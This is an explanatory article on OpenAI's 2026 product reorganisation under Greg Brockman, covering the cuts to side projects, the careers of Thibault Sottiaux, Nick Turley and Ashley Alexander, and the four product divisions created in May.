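# OpenAI's product leadership under Greg Brockman: Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander

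## OpenAI's products and who ran them before May 2026

On 15 May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, put its co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, in permanent charge of its products. Brockman merged the teams behind ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's service for outside developers into one organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Thibault Sottiaux, Nick Turley and Ashley Alexander took the main product jobs under him. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week that spring, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the appointments settled who decides what those users, and many of their employers, get from AI.

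### What the company sells

ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A user types or speaks a request, and a language model (a program that has learned to continue text by training on a huge amount of it) writes a reply. OpenAI offers a basic version for free and charges for fuller ones. In early 2026 it was testing advertisements beside the conversations in the free and cheap versions. Axios thought this would please investors more than users (*OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026).

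Codex is an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A programmer can describe a bug, and Codex reads the project's files, changes the code and runs it to check the fix. It competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI gave Codex its own desktop application only in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT superapp, ‘AI research intern’* (2026). By March some people were already using it for work other than programming, though The Decoder, in *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser into a single desktop superapp* (2026), guessed that this was only a few per cent of its use.

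Outside developers reach the same models through OpenAI's application programming interface (API). A developer's program sends a request to OpenAI's computers and gets the model's output back, and the developer pays for what the program uses. The newsletter article *OpenAI’s Desktop Superapp* reports that OpenAI also launched a web browser, Atlas, in October 2025, built on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Google's Chrome. By August 2026 the company was winding Atlas down, eWeek reported in *OpenAI’s Reset*.

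OpenAI replaced this spread of products with a plan for a "super app", its name for one application that joins ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing. The prospect of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, motivated the plan. A company seeking an IPO has to show outside investors where its money comes from and where it goes. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, Quartz (2026) reported. By April 2026 its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion, but it still expected to lose $14 billion over the year, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI as the company kills its side quests*. Businesses and other organisations supplied more than 40% of the revenue, and their share was rising towards half.

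### From Altman to Simo

Until 2025 the product and business teams worked under Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kevin Weil, who had led product development at Instagram and Twitter, joined in 2024 as chief product officer. Brad Lightcap, who had been at the company since 2018, was chief operating officer. In March 2025 Altman expanded Lightcap's role to cover the whole business and its daily operations, as he announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025).

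Six weeks later, on 7 May 2025, Altman told staff that Fidji Simo would join above both of them as "CEO of Applications" and report to him. OpenAI (2025) published his message the same day. He wrote that he had wanted to wait a few weeks, but a leak had sped things up. He justified the appointment by OpenAI's size. OpenAI had begun as a research laboratory, had become a product company with hundreds of millions of users, and was now also building computing infrastructure, and he wrote that any one of these could be a large company by itself. Simo would take the teams that bring the research to the public, along with what he called the "traditional" company functions. Altman kept research, computing and safety under himself, and said he would stay close to the important decisions elsewhere.

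Simo had joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. She had spent ten years at Facebook, the last two and a half as head of the Facebook app, and had run the grocery delivery company Instacart since August 2021. Kahn (2025) recounted in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that she took Instacart public in 2023 and pushed hard to enlarge its advertising business. OpenAI had not yet done either, but would soon attempt both.

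Altman may also have had a more personal motive. When Lessin and Efrati reported the hire in The Information, a technology publication, they cited two people who said Altman had told them he wasn't interested in running the entire company. Kahn wondered how investors would react, since several had said they were backing Altman himself as much as the technology.

Simo started in August 2025. She was responsible for everything outside research and computing infrastructure, according to Paoli's *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products well* (2025). The Verge, as summarised in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI leadership reshuffle* (2025), expected her to oversee most of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees. It named four senior executives who would report to her: Lightcap, Weil, the chief financial officer Sarah Friar, and Srinivas Narayanan, who led software engineering.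 Her first assignments included ChatGPT's effect on users in mental distress and a programme to certify workers' AI skills. Advertising in ChatGPT, a health service and the super app followed. Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI* (2026) described a company that had "essentially split its organization in two", with Simo running the core business and Altman running research and computing.

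In March 2026 Simo's title changed to "CEO of AGI deployment". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems at least as capable as human experts at most economically valuable mental work. Reuters, in *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), attributed the new title to the company's shift towards robotics, AGI and a single super app. Her duties seem to have stayed much the same. When she went on leave about ten days later, her stand-ins took over products and business operations, which Altman had combined under her in 2025.

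### The cuts of early 2026

OpenAI spent 2025 adding products. It launched Sora, a social app for AI-generated video, in September and Atlas in October, built shopping features into ChatGPT, and began work on a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive. Altman compared this to betting on a series of startups inside the company. But current and former staff told the Wall Street Journal that managers moved computing power between teams at short notice and that people found the strategy hard to follow, according to a summary by The Decoder. They also said the Sora team sat in the research department, although its app was one of the company's best-known consumer products. An agent mode in ChatGPT lost most of its users, reportedly because they didn't know what it was for.

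Anthropic had meanwhile made few bets, nearly all of them on programming and business customers, and was winning in both markets. OpenAI first raised the alarm in December 2025 with an internal "code red", which Lightcap said would force the company to focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). In the second week of March 2026, Simo gave the whole staff a harder message: "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Side quests are optional tasks outside a video game's main story. Simo's priority was productivity, above all at work, and she called Anthropic's success a wake-up call.

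She did not yet say what would be cut. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were still deciding, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) included Sora, Atlas, the shopping tools and ChatGPT Health in its own list of side quests. OpenAI had already started cutting back before the speech. A couple of weeks earlier, The Information had reported that the company was giving up its plan to sell goods directly inside ChatGPT, according to Peers in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*.

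The plan for a super app became public on 19 March. In a memo to staff, Simo wrote that spreading the company over too many apps had slowed it down. She confirmed the plan on X, where she singled out Codex as a new bet that was working and deserved more money and attention. The Decoder and TechSpot drew on the same Wall Street Journal story but differed slightly on who was in charge. The Decoder reported that Brockman was leading the overhaul for the time being and Simo was looking after distribution, while TechSpot reported that Simo was in charge and Brockman was helping with product design and the technical changes. In both accounts, Brockman was involved in the central product two weeks before he had any formal responsibility for products.

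OpenAI dropped Sora on 24 March. The app had topped Apple's App Store charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but its downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to TechCrunch figures cited in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026). The Next Web reported that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 users, half its peak. Three months earlier, Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. Disney's team met with OpenAI about a Sora project on the Monday evening and learned half an hour after the meeting that OpenAI was ending the tool, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Neither company had paid the other. A week before dropping Sora, OpenAI still planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, according to the Journal, but it abandoned that plan too. It also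 said on 24 March that shopping in ChatGPT would focus on browsing products and would no longer handle purchases.

*Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'* (2026), a post on John Gruber's weblog Daring Fireball, is scathing about the super app and calls it the kind of idea that would appeal to someone who had run the Facebook app. Gruber argues that Facebook can get away with a worse product because people stay where their friends are, but ChatGPT users have no friends there to keep them, so those who dislike a crowded app can leave for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. This is a fair warning about the execution, although people whose past conversations, email and calendar all feed one assistant have some reason to stay. Palazzolo found it odd that Simo led OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show, in the same weeks that she was cutting distractions.

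Brockman made the fullest case for the cuts in an April interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. When Kantrowitz asked why a company that seemed to be winning with consumers would turn to business, Brockman disputed the description. He said OpenAI had ranked everything it might build and put two things first: a personal assistant that knows its user, largely for consumers, and an AI that can be handed a hard task and finish it, largely for work. The company did not have enough computing power even for those two, so everything else had to wait.

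His second argument was that Sora's models are "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT and Codex, and that OpenAI lacked the resources to improve two such different families of models at once. OpenAI kept image generation, he said, because it is built on the GPT architecture, so work on one helps the other. OpenAI would continue research on Sora's models, but for robotics.

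The same reasoning lay behind the super app. Besides a model, an agent needs what engineers call a harness, the software that feeds the model information, connects it to files and programs, and determines which actions it can take. OpenAI had several slightly different harnesses in different products and was reducing them to one. Brockman described the Codex app as two things in one, a general harness and an agent that knows how to write software. If the harness is connected to spreadsheets and documents instead of code, it can do office work. That is why OpenAI planned to build the super app from Codex, a tool for programmers, and why Brockman called the visible app the tip of the iceberg.

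Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on one family of models, he answered "absolutely, yes". He said people who were not programmers still found the Codex app hard to use. He also said OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic because OpenAI's models excelled in programming contests but had little exposure to the messy code that real companies have. He thought OpenAI had since caught up.

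The technical argument explains the closing of Sora well but the other cuts less well, since selling goods inside ChatGPT doesn't require a second family of models. Those cuts must be explained by the shortage of computing power and staff time, and probably by the IPO too. Axios pointed out that the consumer projects were unprofitable and drew lawsuits and bad publicity, and that closing Sora removed a whole class of copyright and safety problems before a share sale. Brockman's ranking and Axios's reading are compatible, but a ranking made for an IPO could differ from one made for users, and Brockman spoke only of the applications and the computing power.

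### The April reshuffle

On Friday 3 April Simo told staff in a memo that she was taking medical leave for several weeks. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a disorder of the nervous system that makes the heart race and brings on faintness, and had relapsed shortly before starting at OpenAI. She had put off tests and treatments since then so as not to miss a day of work, she wrote, and had "pushed a little too far". (She did not return to the post; in July she moved to a part-time advisory role, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).)

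Brockman took over the product organisation in her absence. This included the super app, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. The role was a change for him, as he had told Kantrowitz that for the past 18 months he had spent most of his effort on the computing infrastructure and software for training new models.

Friar, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, a former head of the workplace messaging company Slack, divided the business and operations half of Simo's job, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. Dresser got the largest share because she also took over most of Lightcap's duties as he gave up the post of chief operating officer. Kwon took over Lightcap's work with governments, including the "OpenAI for Countries" programme.

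Lightcap moved to "special projects", reporting directly to Altman. His new role was to include overseeing a joint venture with private equity firms, which buy and run whole companies, to sell OpenAI's software to businesses, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). The venture was reportedly valued at $10 billion before any new investment. Private equity firms are attractive partners because one that adopts OpenAI's models can bring in many of the companies it owns at once. Lightcap held the new job for only four months before announcing in August that he was leaving, Fortune (2026) reported.

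The marketing chief, Kate Rouch, stepped down the same week to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, formerly of Meta, filled in. At the time, according to a report in The Information that Hinchliffe cited, Altman wanted the IPO within the year, but Friar doubted that the company was ready.

Two weeks later, on Friday 17 April, three more executives announced that they were leaving. They had very different responsibilities, so their exits left very different gaps.

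Bill Peebles had led Sora. His departure left AI video without a leader, but OpenAI had already decided to close the product. The app and website were to shut on 26 April and the video API on 24 September. Quartz reported that Peebles wrote, on leaving, that research like Sora's needs shelter from a company's main product priorities. But Brockman's policy was to bring research and product closer together.

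Weil had earlier given up the chief product officer's job to found OpenAI for Science, a group that built AI tools for researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) described his exit as one of a string of departures during the product reorganisation. OpenAI broke up the science group when he left. A spokesperson said its work would continue inside the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure, and Prism, its research tool, went to the Codex team. The Next Web said this amounted to dismantling the group. Only the day before, the group had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, so OpenAI was still pursuing science as a use for its models, but without a separate unit for it.

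Narayanan's exit is harder to connect to the side quests, because he was chief technology officer for business applications, the area Simo had told everyone to concentrate on. Over three years he had helped to ship ChatGPT and the API and to build up an applied engineering team that began with about 40 people. He said he was leaving to spend time with his family. Neither The Next Web nor Quartz named a successor when reporting his departure. Of the four executives whom The Verge had expected to work under Simo the previous August, only Friar was still in the same job.

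## The careers of Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander up to spring 2026

By the end of April 2026, most of the executives who had run OpenAI's products and business under Simo had left or changed jobs. Before Brockman promoted them in May, Sottiaux ran Codex, Turley ran ChatGPT and Alexander ran health. Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users* (2026) that Sottiaux went on to lead core product and platform and Turley moved to enterprise. Alexander took charge of consumer products.

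### Thibault Sottiaux

Sottiaux says he wrote one of his first programs at seven because he wanted a computer he could talk to. According to The Org's *Thibault Sottiaux*, he earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and applied mathematics and a master's in computational and applied mathematics at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. He then worked at N-SIDE, where he built predictive models for supplying clinical trials and managing energy. In an interview for Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI’s Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*, he mentioned launching a supply-chain management startup before joining Google. The Org lists no such startup, and it isn't clear whether he meant N-SIDE.

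Google hired him in 2015, and he worked on Maps in London, a job that he says had nothing to do with AI. In April 2018 he moved to DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, where he built infrastructure and tools for researchers. DeepMind had around 400 people when he arrived and focused on grand challenges such as mastering the board game Go. Sottiaux found this inspiring, but he thinks OpenAI's bet on ever larger language models undid a lot of what DeepMind was building. When Google developed its own Gemini models in response, he led the human data team for a while. Such teams organise the people who write and grade the examples a model learns from. His team grew to hundreds of people before the first Gemini models came out.

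He left for OpenAI because he wanted a company closer to his values, with what he called a higher density of talent. The exact date is not public, but his comments in two interviews suggest he joined in mid-2024. He told Cerebral Valley that he arrived just before the September 2024 release of o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In an episode of the podcast Software Engineering Daily recorded about three and a half months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, he said he had joined about a year and a half earlier.

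In 2021, before the product Sottiaux worked on existed, OpenAI gave the name Codex to a model that completed lines of code, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. Sottiaux started at OpenAI making tools to help researchers work faster. Late in 2024 he became convinced that the models would keep improving anyway and that the bottleneck was finding a safe way to use them.

Two prototypes came out of this period. One ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It selected the information likely to matter and prompted OpenAI's o3 model for a solution in a single attempt, so it wasn't really an agent yet. About 50 people inside OpenAI used it straight after its release. The second prototype gathered its own information and worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage from a mistake. It had hundreds of users by early 2025, and OpenAI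 then combined the two projects into one team and one agent.

OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex to the public first, in April 2025, as open-source software. Willison's weblog post *openai/codex* described it as apparently OpenAI's answer to Claude Code. Codex Web followed a month later. Sottiaux has called Codex Web the first public version, but *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) also dates the command-line tool to April.

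Codex Web was the more ambitious of the two. A programmer described a task on a web page, and the agent worked on it alone on one of OpenAI's computers and returned a finished change to the code. At a company event on 13 May 2026, Sottiaux said that programmers had already set up their own computers the way they liked and had to reproduce all of it in OpenAI's cloud (OpenAI, *Codex is for Everyone*, 2026). He said the models also made too many mistakes to work unsupervised and were hard to correct along the way. The team therefore shifted its effort to versions that run on the programmer's own machine.

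Use of Codex increased when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI also trained a version of the model, GPT-5-Codex, to work well inside Codex's harness. Sottiaux told Cerebral Valley that by the end of the year about 95% of OpenAI's software engineers used Codex, and that it reviewed all of the company's code. His team had only about 30 engineers, with researchers and product engineers in a single unit. One person built the extension that puts Codex inside a code editor, running many copies of Codex in the background and merging more than 30 changes on some days. Sottiaux considered that extension the most successful version of Codex at the time.

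Sottiaux explained his ideas for building such an agent on the podcast Dev Interrupted in early 2026. He thinks of the harness as scaffolding that engineers should remove piece by piece as the model becomes able to work without it. Many companies instead keep adding rules to make up for what a model does badly. This helps at first, but the old rules can later stop a better model from using its new abilities. To guard against this, Sottiaux's team tries the same harness with a small, a medium and a large model and checks that the results improve as much as they should.

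His best example is how Codex handles a full context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A job that lasts for hours fills the window. In 2025 the Codex harness dealt with this by summarising the work so far, clearing the window and starting again from the summary. The agent kept losing important information, and users complained. The engineers trained the model to do the summarising rather than write better rules for it. The model could then work through some 20 windows in a row without losing track of the job, and the complaints nearly stopped.

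OpenAI can work like this because it makes both the model and the harness, and Codex only needs to support OpenAI's own models. A company that builds an agent on other firms' models has to either wait for those firms to fix the model or write the extra rules itself. Brockman's plan to run every product on one harness relies on the same advantage, which may be partly why he put Sottiaux in charge of the shared technology.

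Sottiaux was enthusiastic about autonomous agents but cautious about safety. Codex restricts access to the network and files by default. His colleague Ed Bayes, a designer, admitted on Software Engineering Daily that the constant requests for approval could be tiresome. Sottiaux still preferred the safe setting, because without it users give a capable system their own passwords and permissions. He said writing code was the easy case because it can happen inside a sandbox. An agent that deploys software, or repairs a system that thousands of people are using, has to act outside one, and he said how to do that safely was an open question.

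Sottiaux is proud of having made Codex open source, but says the team mishandled the first months by accepting too many outside contributions and losing control of the project. The team then rewrote the whole program in another language, Rust, because it expected millions of agents to run at once and wanted more efficient code. This was hard on the volunteers who had worked on the old version. OpenAI still learned from the openness. Sottiaux said he heard every week from companies that had built on the Codex agent, some of which had adapted it for work unrelated to code, such as editing spreadsheets.

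OpenAI advertised the new Codex desktop app during the February 2026 Super Bowl, and people downloaded it more than a million times in its first week. But Sottiaux, by then head of Codex, said in Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent* that users should probably be able to read code. He said ChatGPT would get a similar experience later, perhaps without the "scary" commands on the screen.

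Three months later Sottiaux said that Codex was for everybody. At the May event he described watching Alexander Embiricos, the lead product manager for Codex, prepare a launch. While the two men talked, Embiricos had several agents collecting updates, messaging colleagues for overdue answers and keeping the plan up to date. Sottiaux said this convinced him that Codex would change more than programming. On some days he was now giving Codex more than a hundred tasks himself, from sorting files to summarising his calendar.

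He also said that most tasks in Codex no longer involved coding. This is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's guess in March that non-coding work made up a few per cent of use, but the two may have been counting different things. Sottiaux pointed out that software engineers spend only 20 to 30% of their time writing code and the rest on bug reports, planning and discussion. He would count an engineer's request to sort bug reports as a non-coding task, whereas The Decoder's guess was about people who are not programmers. So his claim doesn't show that office workers had taken up Codex in large numbers.

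Sottiaux built it with Embiricos, who led the product side, and Andrew Ambrosino, a central developer of the app. Sottiaux's experience was in engineering and in tools for technical people, and he had never led anything with an audience like ChatGPT's.

### Nick Turley

Turley grew up in Itzehoe, in northern Germany, and moved to the United States after school. He studied philosophy and computer science at Brown University and held product management jobs at Dropbox and Instacart, according to OMR's *Nick Turley*. The dates of those jobs are poorly documented, but he left for OpenAI in 2022, so he probably overlapped at Instacart with Simo, who was already its chief executive. The Information profiled him in December 2025, when he was 30, and counted him among OpenAI's most influential leaders. His admirers credited him with getting products started quickly and helping researchers and engineers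 agree.

Turley says he never planned to join OpenAI. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), he recalls asking a former Dropbox colleague who worked at the company to get him off the waiting list for DALL-E 2, its image generator. The colleague told him he would have to interview for a job first. OpenAI was then a research laboratory with little need for a product manager. In Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley*, he remembers that his first task was something like fixing the window blinds.

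ChatGPT grew out of a hackathon in which volunteers from across OpenAI spent a couple of months building prototypes outside their normal jobs. OpenAI already sold its models to developers through the API, but this was a slow way to learn what people wanted, because the developers stood between OpenAI and the users and a change to a model could break their apps. Each prototype had a particular purpose, and they included a meeting assistant and a coding tool. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), notes on one of his interviews, testers kept trying to use the prototypes for other things, and the team concluded that it should release something with no fixed purpose.

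According to Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*, Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter ten days after the decision to ship it. Until the night before, it was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5". Turley's team expected to learn what it could from the demo and shut it down after a month. The underlying model had been available to developers for about six months, so anyone could have built something similar. Turley thinks the difference was that OpenAI made it free and easy to use. It also had no waiting list, so millions of people found uses for it at the same time and showed them to each other.

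OpenAI started the ChatGPT subscription to manage demand. ChatGPT kept going down because OpenAI lacked computing power, and a fee would separate people who really needed it from those who were only curious. In an interview that Willison quoted, Turley recalled having "this kind of panic attack" about the price. He looked up a standard method, the Van Westendorp survey, which asks people at what price a product would seem suspiciously cheap, good value, rather expensive and too expensive. He put the four questions in a Google form and posted it to OpenAI's server on Discord, a chat service.

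OpenAI considered a slightly higher price but settled on $20 a month. The Discord survey gave it a usable answer quickly, though the sample was not representative because people who join a company's Discord server are keener than most customers. Other AI companies then copied the price, and Turley has wondered how much money the industry lost as a result. By March 2026 he expected the pricing to change substantially. He compared unlimited AI for a fixed fee to unlimited electricity, which nobody sells because some customers would use enormous amounts.

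ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025. Turley attributed its growth in roughly equal parts to better models, new features such as web search and memory, and the removal of obstacles. The biggest obstacle was the login requirement, which Altman had wanted to drop from the start.

He made his best-known mistake that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users at once. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. Some people wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

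Turley told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that removing GPT-4o without a transition had been "a miss". He denied that OpenAI had done it to save money. He said most users found a list of models confusing and wanted ChatGPT to choose for them. OpenAI had kept the old models for subscribers to its $200 plan, assuming that the people who cared about them were on that plan, but many were on cheaper ones. His solution was to hide the full list in the settings, much as Apple's macOS looks simple but lets experts change almost anything. He also promised that OpenAI would warn people before retiring GPT-4o.

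Turley restored the model even though overall use of ChatGPT was growing throughout the row. He argued that decisions based on short-term figures tend to ruin a product. The depth of people's attachment was harder to deal with. Turley said he had not wanted to build a chatbot that someone regards as their best friend. OpenAI consulted more than 90 experts on mental health in over 30 countries and began to suggest breaks to people who used ChatGPT for very long stretches. In September, as Willison (2025) records, Turley announced a test in which ChatGPT would pass emotional or sensitive messages to a model better suited to them, even mid-conversation. ChatGPT would tell people which model was active if they asked.

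Turley also reassured Heath that OpenAI had no incentive to keep people in the app longer, because it earned its money from subscriptions. This became less convincing within months, when the company began to test advertising. On BG2Pod, he defended the tests as a way to give people who can't pay, or who have no credit card, access to better models. OpenAI had decided that advertisers must not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would respect users' privacy. These rules are sensible, but a service that sells advertising still earns more when people use it more.

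Turley's larger ambition was to turn ChatGPT into a platform. In October 2025, The Key Executives' *OpenAI’s Nick Turley Envisions ChatGPT as a New Operating System* (2025) described a plan to build it around apps from other companies. Turley had already said that people should be able to start a business on ChatGPT and find customers there, as earlier companies had on the early internet. He also compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-only system that personal computers used before Windows, and was baffled that so many competitors had copied the chat box. The comparison suits his plan, since Windows became valuable largely through other companies' programs. But OpenAI's earlier attempt, which let users make and share customised versions of ChatGPT, had proved more popular in companies than among consumers, and he called it ahead of its time.

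Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, when Google had a strong new model and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had publicly switched to Google's Gemini. OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Turley's interviewer on BG2Pod. The Information wrote that the effort could depend on Turley. He described the code red as a way to get people to drop their own projects and work on one problem together. In this case the problem was the basics: speed, reliability, how ChatGPT sounds and how well it adapts to each user.

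Turley said in March 2026 that the code red had just ended, with the release of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. But the earlier freedom to experiment did not return. In her speech about side quests that same month, Simo prioritized workplace use over the everyday users Turley's team had focused on that winter.

He said ChatGPT's agent mode had failed because the models were slightly too weak, so people never learned to trust it and used it mainly for odd jobs that happened to work, such as moving a company's files to the cloud. He said Codex no longer had this problem, but he thought the general agent would still have to win over consumers, who want to ask for anything without learning how.

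None of the products he was known for by then was mainly for businesses, although companies also used ChatGPT. He came closest to giving a view on selling to companies when he was asked which startups he would bet on. He chose firms that send people into a company to solve its hardest problems with AI. He reasoned that AI had improved fastest at mathematics and programming because the people in AI laboratories understand those fields, and that other kinds of work need people who know that work equally well.

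### Ashley Alexander

Sottiaux and Turley have explained their decisions at length in interviews, but the public record on Alexander contains little beyond job titles and product launches, and almost nothing about education or early career. Alexander was co-head of product at Instagram, Meta's photo and video app, before joining OpenAI in August 2025 as vice president of product for health.

OpenAI had already decided by then that ChatGPT should answer medical questions. Turley argued that month that large technology companies tend to block risky subjects to protect themselves, and that OpenAI would feel "immense regret" if it had a model that did well on medical tests and didn't use it to help people. He wanted the company to consult experts, find out where the model fails and tell users about its limits. Alexander's job was to build products for people who were already asking ChatGPT medical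 questions.

The most important of these was ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In this separate area of ChatGPT, people can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that answers reflect their own test results or exercise. OpenAI presents it as a way to help people deal with doctors, not as a replacement for them. In the same month, the company launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals and other medical organisations. Turley's interviewer said that the code red had delayed health agents. If so, the delay was either short or limited to more ambitious products.

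Alexander's own part in this is difficult to establish. Alexander's title covered the health products, but the health service was also one of Simo's projects, and Turley ran the app that contained it. Turley's decision on the $20 price is well documented, but no comparable decision by Alexander is. OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health through the spring, although Tech Brew had listed it with Sora as a side quest.

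The label "formerly at Instagram" therefore leaves out Alexander's more relevant experience. By 15 May 2026 Alexander had led health products at OpenAI for about nine months. That is a short time, and health was only one part of the consumer job, which also included shopping and personal finance. But personal finance is like health in an important way, because products in both areas become much more useful once people trust them with their private records.

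## The memo of 15 May 2026 and the four divisions

Brockman announced the new jobs in a memo to OpenAI's staff on Friday 15 May. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED and Hayden Field of The Verge saw the memo, and nearly everything the public knows about the new structure comes from their two articles. Other outlets rewrote those articles, sometimes carelessly, and by August a reader could have found three different accounts of who ran ChatGPT.

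### Brockman's reasons

Brockman wrote that OpenAI's product strategy for the year was to go all-in on agents. The company would therefore invest in "a single agentic platform" and "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle*. WIRED quoted another line from the memo, also reported in The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, that gave the aim as "to win across both consumer and enterprise".

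Brockman wanted to combine ChatGPT and Codex into one app as well as run them on one platform. OpenAI could have kept them as separate products that used the same models and harness. Combining them affects the organisation chart, because it is hard for two bosses to share one app.

He also wanted to bring agents to "ChatGPT scale", a phrase TokenFeed took from The Verge's report. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, after growing sixfold since its launch, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Fortune (2026). ChatGPT had roughly 180 times as many users.

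OpenAI was unlikely to close such a gap by persuading people to install a programmer's tool, so it made sense to put the agent in an app they already opened every week, even though ChatGPT's earlier agent mode had failed there. Scale also requires computing power, which OpenAI was already short of, and an agent that works on a task for an hour uses far more of it than a chatbot that writes one reply.

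OpenAI had reason to worry about competition for consumers as well as companies. Over twelve months, ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5%, while Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to SimilarWeb figures reported by The Next Web. ChatGPT was still gaining users, so it was losing share of a growing market. The AI coding company Cursor had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue, and Claude Code was becoming more popular with developers in large companies.

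On 15 May OpenAI merged the teams but not the products. It had not announced a launch date for the joint app. The Next Web described a gradual change in which Codex would first take on more kinds of office work, and ChatGPT and Atlas would join it later.

### Four divisions, four leaders

Brockman divided the product organisation into four divisions. The table combines the remits reported in May with a fuller list of consumer products from Field's August article in The Verge, *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Reports conflict on which division includes ChatGPT, so the table puts it in the most likely one, the core division.

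| Division | Leader | Previous job at OpenAI | Remit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Head of Codex | What all customers share: ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| Enterprise products | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT | Products for companies and for "critical industries" |
| Consumer products | Ashley Alexander | Vice president for health products | Products for individuals, including health, shopping and personal finance |
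| Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of applications | The systems beneath the products, the advertising business, the analysis of data, and the work of gaining and keeping users |

The Next Web says Sottiaux's division is responsible for the core product and platform for consumers, companies and developers, so Turley and Alexander have to build on what its engineers make. If a bank wanted a record of everything an agent does with its files, for example, Turley's staff would hear the request and could design the feature, but they would need Sottiaux's division to change the agent itself.

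Products are split between Turley and Alexander according to who the customer is, so some subjects are divided between them. Health is the clearest case. Taken literally, the new chart gives ChatGPT for Healthcare, the hospital version, to Turley and ChatGPT Health to Alexander, even though both need the same medical testing. In May it was unclear whether OpenAI would actually separate them.

Raji had been chief technology officer of applications, the side of the company that Simo had run. The areas in Raji's new portfolio are related. Growth teams want to know which changes make users come back, and advertising teams want to know which advertisements users respond to. Both need data scientists to measure the results, and systems that can deliver a change to hundreds of millions of people.

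The "infrastructure" in Raji's title probably means the software and computer systems that keep the products running, with data-centre construction and the supply of computing power left to Brockman. Brockman kept responsibility for what The Next Web calls AI infrastructure, including Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. In August, Field also listed the company's "scaling arm" separately from the "core infrastructure" grouped with advertising and growth.

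Some coverage of the memo left out Raji, to whom Brockman gave both advertising and growth. The Decoder named Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander but omitted the fourth division. The Next Web mentioned four "pillars" but named only Sottiaux and Turley as leaders. Anyone who read only the three names would naturally assume that Alexander controlled the advertising, because the head of consumer products at many companies is also responsible for user growth and revenue, and the people who saw ChatGPT's advertisements were mostly individuals.

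On the chart, when someone asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy, Sottiaux's division provides the conversation and the agent that searches for shoes, Alexander's provides the tool that compares them, and Raji's provides any advertisement that appears alongside. Raji's staff might want to make the advertisement more prominent, while Alexander's staff might fear that this would make the comparison look paid for. Neither leader outranks the other, and only Brockman is above both. Separating advertising from the consumer products may protect a team like Alexander's from advertising targets, but it also means that the person responsible for those products can't simply refuse the advertisements.

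### Who runs ChatGPT

Before the memo this was easy to answer, since Turley ran ChatGPT. Afterwards, reports pointed variously to Sottiaux, Alexander and Turley.

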